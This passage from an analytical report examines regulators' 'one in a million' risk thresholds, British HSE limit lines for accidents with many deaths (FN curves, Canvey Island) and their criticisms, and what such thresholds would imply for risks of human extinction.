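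There is also no obvious reason to choose a ten-thousandth of the background risk over a thousandth. If a regulator set the limit as a share of background risk, a country with twice the death rate would get a limit twice as loose, although its people already face more danger.

### Risks people already accept

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much risk society accepts by looking at what people do. According to Cornwell and Meyer, Starr measured deaths per person per hour of exposure for various activities and compared them with the average yearly benefit per participant. People seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose, such as rock climbing, than from risks others imposed on them.

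Starr's ratio of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks doesn't justify one in a million, because the ratio is per hour of exposure and HSE's limits are per year. HSE found that the riskiest large groups of workers accepted a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. Dividing that by Starr's 1,000 gives one in a million, but it mixes the two units. Suppose someone skis for 50 hours a year and lives beside a chemical plant for all 8,760. If skiing is 1,000 times riskier per hour, it is only about six times riskier per year, which is closer to the factor of ten that HSE used between workers and the public. Dividing the workers' figure by six gives about 1 in 6,000 a year, far above one in a million.

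Starr's method also assumes that people who put up with a risk have accepted it. Fischhoff, in *Acceptable Risk*, lists what a bare probability leaves out, including whether people know about the risk, chose it, or are compensated for it, and what the alternatives are. A tenant who can't afford to move away from a refinery may tolerate its risk without having agreed to it.

The risk an agency accepts depends heavily on context. For a soldier on a one-year deployment, the US Army accepts a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk of cancer from chemical exposure, a hundred times the FDA's limit. According to the notes on military and radiation limits, the Army called this a policy decision. It justified the level partly by pointing out that EPA accepts risks that high and OSHA accepts higher ones. Agencies that cite each other in this way can make a number look well established without adding evidence for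 it.

### Limited time and money

Regulators can't investigate everything. *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes* (Shrader-Frechette, 2024) reports that more than 80,000 chemicals registered in the United States have never been properly tested. About 60,000 of them were already in use when Congress passed the main chemicals law in 1976. Testing those at the required pace of 20 a year would take about 3,000 years. An agency with this backlog has good reason not to spend time on risks it already believes are tiny.

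Money is limited too. Kelly cites an estimate that proposed rules for hazardous-waste incinerators would have cost $288 million per cancer case avoided. *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks* reports survey evidence that people will pay a lot to reduce small, unfamiliar risks, and warns that a government guided by such reactions may neglect larger known ones.

This is a strong argument for having some cut-off, but it doesn't show that the cut-off should be one in a million. Whether a risk deserves attention depends on how many people bear it and how much it would cost to remove, and a limit on individual risk takes neither into account. A cut-off may also save less work than expected, because someone has to estimate a risk before ignoring it, as the FDA did with the two cosmetic dyes.

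### Cautious models

Because the FDA's method gives an upper bound, the true cancer risk at the permitted dose may be far below one in a million, and might be zero. Kelly adds that the FDA's limit may therefore be even smaller compared with background risk than it appears from the raw figures.

That makes the FDA's limit easier to accept, but it would do the same for a limit of 1 in 100,000 calculated by the same method. It doesn't help HSE where the risk estimates come from accident records. The models are also not cautious in every respect. Regulators commonly allow a factor of ten for differences in people's sensitivity to a chemical, and Shrader-Frechette thinks the factor should probably be 100. UCSF PRHE (2025), a programme on reproductive health and the environment at the University of California, San Francisco, urged EPA to use at least 42, and a further factor of ten for exposure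 early in life. Agencies mostly use such factors for harms other than cancer, so they are only indirectly relevant to the FDA's figure. Mixtures are a more direct problem. Shrader-Frechette reports that in about 5% of them the chemicals together do between two and a hundred times as much harm as the sum of their separate effects, which an assessment of one chemical at a time would miss.

### Asking people directly

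Adam Finkel and Branden Johnson asked members of the public what risk they would ignore. Their 2023 study had 1,350 participants in two separate samples. People in the first sample got a short lesson in probability, then imagined a consumer product that gave off chemicals or radiation and could cause a rare, incurable and rapidly fatal disease. They named the lifetime chance of death they would consider effectively zero, and the chance so high that they would object on ethical grounds to ever facing it. The second sample answered similar questions about what regulations cost them each year.

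The typical answers were 1 in 770,000 for a negligible risk and 1 in 570 for an intolerable one. A negligible cost was typically $25 a year, and an intolerable one was $775 a year.

Shrader-Frechette reads the first result as support for the standard one-in-a-million level, but it supports the FDA's version much better than HSE's. Spread over 70 years, a risk of 1 in 770,000 is about 1 in 54 million a year, close to the FDA's 1 in 70 million. HSE's limit of one in a million a year adds up to a lifetime risk about 54 times what the respondents called negligible. HSE's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, adds up to 1 in 143 over a lifetime, four times what they called intolerable.

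It is unclear how far the survey's answers can be trusted. One participant set the intolerable level at 1 in 35, the chance of a teacher calling on you when you don't know the answer. Shrader-Frechette points out that 30% of the risk sample got none of four elementary probability questions right, and another 43% got only one or two. Someone who struggles with probabilities may well answer "one in a million" because it is a familiar way of saying "hardly ever", in which case the answers partly reflect a figure of speech.

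Shrader-Frechette also objects to the question itself. It presupposes that a risk above zero can be "effectively zero". It describes the risk as involuntary, yet the risk comes from a consumer product, which people usually choose to buy. The survey also reminded participants that separate risks can add up but did not indicate how many they already faced.

### A thousand negligible risks

The adding-up problem is easy to state. Suppose a person faces 1,000 independent hazards, each at exactly one in a million. The chance that at least one of them does harm is

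1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009995, or about 1 in 1,000.

A thousand hazards that each just meet a one-in-a-million limit together pose a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Under the FDA's limit, that is a lifetime risk of cancer, and it equals the risk that Justice Stevens thought a reasonable person might consider significant. Under HSE's limit, it is an annual risk of death, the highest that HSE will tolerate for any worker. About 1 in 15 people exposed to that risk for 70 years would die from it.

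Few people, if any, live near a thousand plants or eat a thousand residues at the maximum level, so the real total will usually be much lower. But Shrader-Frechette cites estimates that just four carcinogens (arsenic, acrylamide, benzene and DDT) give 83 million Americans a cancer risk above 1 in 1,000.

A regulator could respond by limiting the total risk instead. For a thousand hazards to have a combined risk of one in a million, each would have to stay at one in a billion. Someone would then have to keep track of the number of hazards, and the risk allowed for a new product would depend on how many others came before it.

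Whether a hazard falls below a threshold can depend on how an analyst describes it. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, imagines a rule that ignores any risk below 1 in 15,000. A house has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing one type of asbestos and the same chance of containing another. An analyst who lists the two types separately can ignore both, but one who lists them together as "asbestos" gets a risk of 1 in 10,000 and cannot ignore it.

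The moral philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to ignore tiny chances when they affect very many people or recur many times. He imagined nuclear engineers who ignored every chance of one in a million or less, while each of a reactor's many components had a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically. If there were, for illustration, 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each, the engineers would ignore 100,000 chances a day and could expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

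A defender of the cut-off can fairly reply that these engineers apply it to the wrong thing, because a competent analyst adds up all the ways a reactor could fail before comparing the total with a limit. But a limit on individual risk still doesn't add up the risk across everyone who bears it. In a population the size of the United States, a one-in-a-million risk of death for each person means hundreds of deaths. A defender might say that the benefits are worth those deaths, which may be true, but a regulator who weighs deaths against benefits is no longer ignoring the risk.

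### Would an ideal regulator use a cut-off?

Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, asks whether a perfectly rational and conscientious regulator would ever have a reason to ignore risks below a threshold, and finds no such reason in the main moral theories. If a regulator judges policies by their expected consequences, a risk of one in two million counts half as much as a risk of one in a million of the same harm. The risk counts for less as its probability falls, but there is no level below which the regulator can ignore it.

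A theory of rights looks more promising, since it seems plausible that one person wrongs another only by imposing more than a trivial risk. Adler's counterexample is a thrill-seeker who deliberately risks someone else's life with a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If it explodes, the thrill-seeker has surely wronged the victim, even though the risk was only a tenth of the one-in-a-million threshold.

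Adler thinks that a believer in rights should judge a risk by what is gained from imposing it. Suppose a polluting process kills ten people a year, imposes individual risks of up to 1 in 10,000, and saves $70 million a year compared with a cleaner one. If each life is worth $6 million, the benefit is only 7/6 of the harm, and anyone who takes rights seriously would demand a much better ratio. If the risks and the savings both fall by a factor of 100, no individual's risk exceeds one in a million, but the ratio is still 7/6, so the process is still wrong. If only the risks fall by that factor, the ratio rises to about 117 and the process may well be justified. The individual risk is the same in the last two cases, so it can't explain why only one of them may be justified.

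The best reply, which Adler accepts in part, is that regulators have limited time and brainpower, so a cut-off might save enough effort to make up for its occasional mistakes. But it is hard to know which cut-offs do. To calculate whether a full analysis is worth skipping, a regulator would need to know its result, which means doing the analysis. An agency could partly solve this problem by fully analysing a sample of small risks and checking how often the cut-off gave the wrong answer.

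Smith argues that even an ideal reasoner may need to ignore some risks. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war if you refuse. You don't believe the threat, but you can't rule it out. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it is real, and the war would kill several billion people, then refusing leads to several expected deaths. A strict expected-value calculation therefore favors handing over the wallet, but most people would think it reasonable to keep it.

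This is a good reason to doubt that anyone should always follow the expected value, but it gives little support to the regulators' number, because the chance in the example is a thousand times smaller than one in a million. Smith also rejects a cut-off based on probability, partly because of the asbestos problem, and proposes ignoring outcomes so abnormal that they would need a special explanation if they happened. That test may not justify ignoring a cancer that strikes one person in a million at random, since it may need no more explanation than a winning lottery ticket.

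### Whose risk, and over how large a group?

Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a cut-off fails even as a rule of thumb, because any sensible threshold has to depend on how many people face the risk. A lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 might seem negligible to a community of 100 people, but in a world of 10²⁰ people, even a risk of one in a trillion would mean 100 million deaths.

So a regulator has to choose the group whose combined risk it will assess. If five million people live in 5,000 towns of 1,000, and each person has a one-in-a-million risk of death, any one town has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing somebody. Its council might reasonably ignore that, but the chance of at least one death across the country is over 99%. If each town decides for itself, they will all ignore a risk that is almost certain to kill someone. If the government decides for everyone, Lundgren and Stefánsson think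 it must also consider future people and all the other risks they will face, which nobody can predict. The cut-off would then save no effort, and saving effort was the best argument for it.

In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, Aven and Seif (2022) defend the principle as a useful way to handle risk in practice. The choice Lundgren and Stefánsson pose looks too stark for practical use. A regulator can estimate how many people will use a product over the next few decades without forecasting the whole future, and US agencies in the 1980s acted at lower individual risks when more people were exposed. A government also cannot reject every project that is nearly certain to kill one person among millions, since that would rule out almost any large building project.

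Their other example is harder to answer. An analyst has to rank paints for a playground by their risk to health. Two of them cost the same and are equally good, except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare genetic condition. If that risk is below the threshold, ignoring it means ranking the two paints equally, even though one is safer. HSE's version of the threshold avoids this mistake because a company below it must still take any reasonably practicable precaution, which would certainly include choosing the safer paint.

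## Why is a limit per person not enough for disasters?

Two hazards could each expose the same million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. The first might kill about one person a year, at random, in separate accidents. The second might kill all million people at once about once in a million years, and harm no one in the other years.

Both hazards have the same individual risk and the same expected deaths, one a year, as did the two versions of a plant at the start of this report. But over 70 years the first will kill about 70 people, and almost certainly between 40 and 100. The second has a 1 in 14,300 chance of killing everybody over that time, and otherwise will kill nobody.

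The first hazard kills people independently of one another, whereas the second kills either everyone or no one.

HSE faces this problem when it advises on building near chemical works. Suppose a developer wants to put a supermarket where a resident would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Someone who shops there for an hour a week spends 1/168 as much time on the site as a resident who never leaves home, so their risk is about 1 in 17 million a year. That is far below one in a million, but a single release of gas could reach hundreds of people in the shop. HSE therefore assesses the shop as if it were housing, rather than by the risk to each shopper. A supermarket with 300 people in it at its busiest counts as 30 houses.

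O'Donnell (2009) explains in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment for land use* that this method accounts for the size of the new building but not for how many people already live near the works. O'Donnell worked for HSE on a project to fill that gap. Nearly a decade later, there was still no agreement to use the total risk to the local population in planning decisions, according to *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018).

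A limit per person stays the same however many others are exposed, so a company that wants to limit the risk of ten people dying at once needs a separate criterion for accidents of that size. Stanley and colleagues, who are safety consultants, describe companies that wrongly derive this criterion from the limit per person, reasoning that if a risk of 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, the tolerable risk for ten people must be one in a million.

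### How an FN curve works

An FN curve is the usual basis for such a criterion. *N* is a number of deaths, and *F* is how often accidents that kill *N* or more people happen. Suppose a chemical works could have three kinds of fatal accident:

- a fire that kills 1 person, once in 200 years (0.005 a year)
- an explosion that kills 10 people, once in 2,000 years (0.0005 a year)
- a toxic cloud that kills 200 people, once in 10,000 years (0.0001 a year)

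All three accidents kill at least one person, so *F* at one death is their sum, 0.0056 a year. Only the explosion and the cloud kill ten or more, so *F* at ten deaths is 0.0006. Only the cloud kills 200, so *F* at 200 deaths is 0.0001. On a graph, *F* falls in steps as the number of deaths increases. Analysts usually use logarithmic scales for both axes so that accidents with one death and accidents with a thousand fit on the same page.

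TU Delft's textbook chapter *Risk Curve* points out that the area under the curve, when drawn on linear axes, equals the expected deaths per year. For the chemical works, the area is 1 × 0.0056 + 9 × 0.0006 + 190 × 0.0001 = 0.03 deaths a year. Multiplying each accident's deaths by its frequency and adding the results gives the same total.

Although both hazards put a million people at risk, their curves on such a graph are very different. The first hazard's curve starts at one accident a year and ends at one death. The second hazard's curve is a flat line at one in a million a year, from one death to a million.

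### What the slope of a limit line means

To turn the graph into a test, a regulator draws a limit line across it. A site passes if its curve is on or below the line at every number of deaths. The line usually has the form

*F* = *L* / *N*^α, or log *F* = log *L* − α log *N*,

where *L* is the highest permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with a slope of −α. The table compares the chemical works with two such lines, both of which allow a fatal accident once in 100 years:

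| Deaths | How often the works kills this many or more | Limit, slope of −1 | Limit, slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 179 years | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 100 years |
| 10 | 1 in 1,667 years | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 200 | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 20,000 years | 1 in 4 million years |

With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. The works fails only because the toxic cloud is twice as likely as the line allows. With a slope of −2, which the Dutch have used, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. The explosion is then six times as likely as the line allows, and the cloud is 400 times as likely.

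Risk analysts call a slope of −1 neutral because the number of deaths in an accident multiplied by its permitted frequency is the same for accidents of every size. They call a steeper line "averse" to large accidents because it permits fewer expected deaths from them than from small ones.

Measured against a neutral line that allows one fatal accident a year, the two hazards from the opening example are again equal. Both are exactly at the limit, the first at one death and the second at a million deaths, where the line allows one accident in a million years. A line with a slope of −2 through the same starting point allows an accident with a million deaths only once in a trillion years, so the second hazard exceeds that limit by a factor of a million. An FN curve shows the difference between the hazards, but a regulator who thinks the second is worse also has to choose a line steeper than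 the neutral one.

### Is a large accident worse than its death toll?

In 1992 HSE thought that people take one accident with many deaths more seriously than the same number of separate deaths. It suggested that this was partly because large accidents also do other kinds of damage. Besides killing people, Chernobyl disrupted the region, reduced electricity production and frightened people in other countries. HSE classed the harms from such an event as human, monetary or political. In principle an analyst could put a monetary value on all three, multiply by the probability and compare the result with the benefits of nuclear power. HSE admitted that there was no agreed way to set those values, so it counted deaths instead.

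Later research gave less support to the idea that the number of deaths alone matters. O'Donnell cites a literature review that found little evidence of a general aversion to accidents with many deaths. People seemed to care more about how dreadful an accident was, whether a company or the government was to blame, and whether it was a sign of further dangers. A second report for HSE found some support for considering the size of an accident in the overall decision, but most opinion opposed including it in the risk calculation.

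One reason is that a steep slope implies enormous costs. *F-N Criterion lines*, a set of slides by the engineering consultant Høj, starts from a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing one death. A slope of −2 multiplies the weight of each death by the number of people killed in the accident. If 1,000 people die, each death therefore counts as 7 billion francs, and the whole accident as 7 trillion. If the extra weight stands for indirect damage, the accident would have to do almost 7 trillion francs' worth, when the whole world produced less than 100 trillion a year. Høj recommends estimating the indirect damage separately. That is good advice for a chemical works, where an analyst can put a rough price on lost buildings and contaminated land, but it is harder to follow for a disaster with no precedent.

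Giving extra weight to large accidents also lets developers lower their score by splitting up a project, which O'Donnell calls "salami slicing". Suppose a regulator squares the number of deaths, and a developer wants to house 100 people within reach of an explosion that would kill them all. A single application scores 100², or 10,000. If the developer instead submits ten applications, each for ten people, the total is 10 × 10², or 1,000, although the same 100 people face the same danger.

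### Canvey Island

Britain's limits on accidents with many deaths come mostly from the case of Canvey Island, on the Thames estuary, which had a cluster of refineries and fuel stores close to people's homes. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a reference work on industrial accidents, the case began with a proposal to withdraw planning permission for another refinery. HSE had the risks of the whole area studied and published the first report in 1978.

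*Risques inherents aux differentes sources d'energie*, an article in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the study's estimates of an individual's risk of a fatal accident. The risk from the existing plants was 530 in a million a year, which improvements could cut to 130. With the planned plants included, the risk was 920 in a million before improvements and 140 after. Improving the old plants would therefore reduce the risk far more than refusing the new ones. Even after the improvements, the risk was slightly above the 1 in 10,000 (100 in a million) that HSE later set as the most any member of the public should bear.

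HSE calculated that the improvements had reduced the chance of a major accident to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE then treated that judgement as evidence of how much risk society would tolerate elsewhere.

In 1992 HSE compared the risk at Canvey with two others. The government had specified that the chance of a freak tide overtopping the Thames Barrier must be less than 1 in 1,000 a year, and the predicted chance of an air crash in Britain killing 500 or more people was also 1 in 1,000. HSE inferred that 1 in 1,000 a year was roughly the highest chance of a major disaster that people would tolerate when they had little choice, and that they would want it reduced to 1 in 5,000 if possible. Where society had a choice, as with nuclear power, it might reasonably demand a lower risk.

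Three examples are not much evidence for a national standard. Canvey's plants already existed, and closing them would have been expensive, so leaving them open doesn't show that the public would have agreed to build them. Nobody had chosen the figure for air crashes as a limit.

For nuclear power, HSE chose an accident about as bad as a disaster at Canvey, one that would eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people. It used a range because the toll could vary so much with the weather. In 1988 it had suggested that one such accident in 10,000 years, from a whole programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. By 1992 it thought a limit for the whole programme was difficult or impossible to set, because nobody knew how many reactors utilities would propose or how safe future designs would be. It proposed limiting the risk at each plant instead.

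HSE estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would be about as likely as Canvey to kill hundreds of people. Dividing Canvey's 1 in 5,000 annual chance equally among them gives each reactor a chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 250,000 a year.

### The limits of 1991 and 2001

In 1991, a government advisory committee published the first full limit line based on Canvey, in a study of dangerous goods on roads, on railways and in ports. The committee took Canvey's risk to be a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident with 500 deaths, and drew a line with a slope of −1 through that point. The line marked the highest risk that it thought any local community should face. A parallel line a thousand times lower marked the risks it considered negligible.

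Besides the figure of 500 deaths, HSE says elsewhere in the same 1992 document that the 1 in 5,000 accident at Canvey could cause more than 1,500 casualties. Casualties normally include the injured, so both numbers could be right, but HSE doesn't explain how they are related. If the true death toll had been 1,500, a line based on it would have allowed three times as many deaths at the same frequency.

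The committee also wanted to know whether a port's risk was high for the amount of trade it handled. It divided Canvey's risk by the tonnage of dangerous goods there, then multiplied the result by the tonnage at each other port to get that port's scrutiny level. A port with a fifth of Canvey's tonnage would get special scrutiny if its risk approached a fifth of Canvey's, even though that was well below the limit. The limit applied to one community and didn't settle how many communities could be exposed to that much risk. The same calculation for all of Britain's tonnage gave a national scrutiny level, but the committee couldn't decide whether a risk that high would be intolerable for the country as a whole.

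In 2001 HSE published a limit of its own. It proposed that a single industrial site should not have an accident that kills 50 or more people with a frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year. The frequency is the same as in 1991, but the number of deaths is a tenth as large. HSE gave only this one point, and its later guidance for chemical sites extended it with a slope of −1. That guidance also placed the boundary of the broadly acceptable region a hundred times below the limit. The two sets of lines compare as follows:

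| | 50 or more deaths | 500 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 limit, for a community | 1 in 500 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 2001 limit, for a single site | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 50,000 a year |
| 1991 negligible line | 1 in 500,000 a year | 1 in 5 million a year |
| Lower line in the later guidance | 1 in 500,000 a year | 1 in 5 million a year |

The upper limit became ten times stricter, while the lower line did not change. HSE gave no reason for this. It wrote in 2001 that its criteria were based on Canvey and that the advisory committee had endorsed the Canvey limit, but did not mention that the numbers differed.

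The wording of the two limits suggests two possible reasons why the 2001 limit is stricter. The 1991 limit covers everything that threatens a community, which at Canvey meant several plants, whereas the 2001 limit covers only what one company controls in one place. If ten sites near a town each just met the 2001 limit, the town's total risk would equal the 1991 limit. HSE also said that the 2001 limit was meant particularly for hazards that society has some choice about accepting, and it had written in 1992 that people might demand a lower risk in such cases. Either reason would justify a stricter limit, but not specifically one that is ten times stricter.

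The change made a practical difference. In the early 1990s HSE proposed that the shelter where an oil platform's crew would wait out a fire should fail less than once in 1,000 years. If a failure killed all 100 people on a platform, a rate of once in 1,000 years would fall exactly on the 1991 line but would be ten times too high under the 2001 line.

### What HSE does with the limits

When HSE estimated the risks around Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites, about 50 exceeded the 2001 limit, according to O'Donnell. HSE did not order them to close. Its guidance for chemical sites, since withdrawn, called the region above the line "uncomfortably high" rather than intolerable, and said its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. HSE hoped that companies would voluntarily make cheap improvements and replace dangerous plant with safer plant as it wore out.

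Under the ALARP duty, a possible disaster can still affect what the law requires. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* is guidance on the documents that the most hazardous sites must submit. It quotes a principle from the agency's lawyers that anyone judging whether a precaution costs too much should consider the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". An operator might therefore have to pay for a safety system even if each neighbour's risk is already low.

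HSE described the 2001 limit as directly applicable only to major industrial installations, and warned that it may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It said that, with little else available, FN curves were a helpful tool "if used sensibly".

Domestic gas shows why the limit for one kind of hazard can't simply be applied to another. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from gas in Great Britain was 1 in 1,510,000 a year, just inside the broadly acceptable region for individuals. In a population of about 57 million, that is roughly 38 deaths a year. The 2001 line, extended down to a single death, allows one fatal accident in 100 years, so the national gas supply would exceed it thousands of times. The comparison is meaningless because the line is for one site and gas reaches millions of homes.

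HSE took enforcement action against landlords who skipped gas safety checks because, it wrote, public concerns in such cases "override averaged numerical considerations". Neither kind of limit accounts for these concerns. The deaths mostly came a few at a time, so HSE was not reacting to a disaster. Its reasoning fits the research O'Donnell describes, in which people care more about blame than about the number of deaths.

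### The objection to limit lines

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that regulators shouldn't use limit lines at all. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates the 1997 paper's two objections with a worked example.

The first is that a line tests only the point on the curve where the site comes closest to the limit or exceeds it most. Høj compares two systems that both just meet a line with a slope of −1. One has a single kind of accident and 0.01 expected deaths a year. The other has accidents of every size, follows the line along its whole length, and has 0.075 expected deaths a year. The two are equally tolerable under the line, although the second kills 7.5 times as many people on average.

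The same gap appears in HSE's figures. HSE converted its 2001 line into a limit of 75,000 expected deaths, apparently per million years, which is 0.075 a year. This is the total for a site whose curve follows the line from one death to 1,000. A site whose only possible accident kills 50 people once in 5,000 years is also exactly at the limit on the FN graph, but it has 0.01 expected deaths a year, less than a seventh of what the converted limit allows.

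Evans and Verlander consider their second objection more serious. They argue that limit lines can give inconsistent answers when a regulator looks at two systems separately and then together. In the worked example, the line allows accidents with *N* or more deaths 1/*N* times a year:

1. System 1 kills 10 people once in 10 years. The line allows exactly that, so it is just tolerable.
2. System 2 kills 100 people once in 100 years. It is also just tolerable.
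3. The two together should be just tolerable against a limit twice as high, 2/*N*.
4. Accidents with 10 or more deaths now happen 0.11 times a year, against a limit of 0.2. The combined system reaches only 55% of its limit. At 100 deaths it reaches 50%.

Two systems that were each at their limit now appear to be well below it, though nothing about them has changed. If each system instead exceeded its own limit by 50%, the two together would still reach only 82.5% of the combined limit. A company that owned both could therefore make two intolerable risks count as tolerable by submitting them as one.

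A regulator could refuse to double the limit, as under HSE's 2001 criterion, which applies a single limit to everything a company controls on one site. The original two systems each pass on their own, but if one company owns both on the same site, accidents with 10 or more deaths happen 0.11 times a year, which is above the limit of 0.1, so the site fails. Any fixed limit per site has this second problem, including a limit on expected deaths. Only FN lines have the first problem. A limit on expected deaths avoids it because expected deaths add up.

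O'Donnell mentions the concern that FN curves are poor tools for decisions, but lists "no significant disadvantages" for them and cites a 1998 paper by I. L. Hirst in response. The practical defence is that an FN curve contains more information than a single number, and that analysts know how to use it. It shows whether most expected deaths come from frequent small accidents or rare large ones, which helps a company decide what to fix. In the scheme O'Donnell describes, the curve's position would initially guide HSE's advice, and officials would then consider the details.

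This is a better argument for drawing the curve than for using the line to judge a site. An official can study the whole curve without passing or failing a site on its worst point. HSE had partly accepted this. Its guidance for chemical sites made expected deaths the preferred measure, after research questioned giving large accidents extra weight.

Evans and Verlander would replace the lines with a rule that minimises "expected disutility", the average harm from accidents. The rule is consistent, but a regulator has to decide how harm increases with the number of deaths. If harm increases in proportion to deaths, the rule minimises expected deaths, and the two hazards that each threaten a million people are again equally bad. To rank the second one as worse, the regulator has to decide how much worse it is for a million people to die together than one at a time.

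## What would the threshold mean for an event that could kill everyone?

If an event kills everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability that it happens. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per year is therefore exactly at HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk to an individual. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths from such an event is about 8,300 a year.

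The FDA's figure would be stricter if applied to deaths from an event that could kill everyone. A one-in-a-million risk over a 70-year lifetime works out to about 119 expected deaths a year worldwide.

Risks from separate hazards add up, as they do for one person. If a hundred projects each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing everyone, the chance that one of them would do so within 70 years would be about 1 in 143.

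HSE would not accept the risk of such an event on the individual-risk figure alone. In 2001 it wrote that it considers both individual risk and "societal concerns" before it calls a risk broadly acceptable. It also believed that society rejects some risks, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. But it gave no figure for such consequences, so anyone who wants one has to extend a rule that HSE made for something else.

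### Stretching the British limits

The calculations below are illustrations. No regulator applies any of them to human extinction.

One approach is to extend the British limit lines for accidents with many deaths. With a slope of −1, the 1991 line allows 0.1 expected deaths a year from accidents of any one size (500 deaths once in 5,000 years), and the 2001 limit allows 0.01 (50 deaths at the same frequency). Dividing by 8.3 billion deaths gives the permitted probability of extinction:

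- 1991 line: 0.1 / 8.3 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ a year
- 2001 line: 0.01 / 8.3 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹² a year

A slope of −2 from the 2001 point gives a permitted probability of 1/5,000 × (50 / 8.3 billion)², or about 7 × 10⁻²¹ a year.

These results depend on extrapolating the lines a very long way. Extinction would kill 166 million times as many people as the accident in HSE's 2001 limit, and HSE doubted that the limit was valid even for a burst dam. The lines also apply to one site or one community, so extending them treats all of humanity as the neighbours of a single factory. An activity that benefits the whole world might justify a higher permitted risk than a factory does.

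But it is hard to say how much larger. Suppose each of Britain's 1,400 major hazard sites had 0.01 expected deaths a year. The total would be 14 a year in a country of some 60 million, or about 1 in 4 million per person. If the whole world were allowed expected deaths in the same proportion, the permitted chance of extinction would also be about 1 in 4 million a year, close to the figure we started with. Whenever the permitted number of expected deaths grows in proportion to the population, the rule becomes a limit on risk per person again. The extended lines give a much lower figure only because they hold the permitted deaths fixed while the population at risk grows.

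### Comparing with the natural risk of extinction

HSE also defended one in a million as a ten-thousandth of the background risk of death. For extinction, the equivalent background risk is the chance that humanity dies out from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes.

Nobody can directly measure the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes, but the length of time that humans have survived limits how high it could plausibly be. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) assumes a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so that the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so the paper treats a rate that high as almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the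 chance would have been about 10%, which makes such a rate unlikely but not impossible. If the count starts with the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the annual risk that gives a 10% chance of survival is 1 in 870,000.

A ten-thousandth of those three rates is about 7 × 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁰ a year. The strictest figure assumes that earlier human species count as part of our own record. All three rates are upper bounds, and the true natural rate may be far lower. The fossil record contains five major mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 100 million years. If natural events would end humanity only that often, a ten-thousandth of the natural risk would be about 10⁻¹² a year.

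One objection to this method is that we could not have found ourselves in a species that died out early, so a long record of survival may be partly a selection effect. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own past. In the simplest model, where that ability arises by chance at a constant rate, the ceilings rise by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if the ability was almost impossible to develop early, which they find implausible.

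| Basis for the limit | Highest chance of extinction per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit per person | 10⁻⁶ | 8,300 |
| Ten-thousandth of the 1 in 870,000 ceiling | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 1 |
| 1991 line, slope of −1 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 |
| 2001 line, slope of −1 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| 2001 point, slope of −2 | 7 × 10⁻²¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The alternatives differ by a factor of more than ten billion, so they can't be used to set a specific limit. But they all imply that one in a million a year is too high by a factor of at least several thousand. The natural record is more direct evidence that it is too high. One in a million is nearly as high as the ceiling of 1 in 870,000 on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, so a single artificial hazard that just met HSE's limit could add as much extinction risk as nature poses, or many times more.

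The comparison works only with natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human activity now poses the greater danger. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000. If the background included such risks, the limit would loosen as the world became more dangerous.

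### Three in a million at Los Alamos

The earliest reported limit on the risk of a global catastrophe was close to one in a million. During the Second World War, scientists on the American atomic bomb project considered whether a bomb might set off an unstoppable reaction in the air or the oceans. In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that the tests would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, but the calculated figure was slightly less.

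Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, could not find where this figure came from. The wartime analysis was an argument from established physics that the reaction would not spread, and it contained no estimate of the probability. Kent (2003) reports in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had made the number up and that it was "far, far too large".

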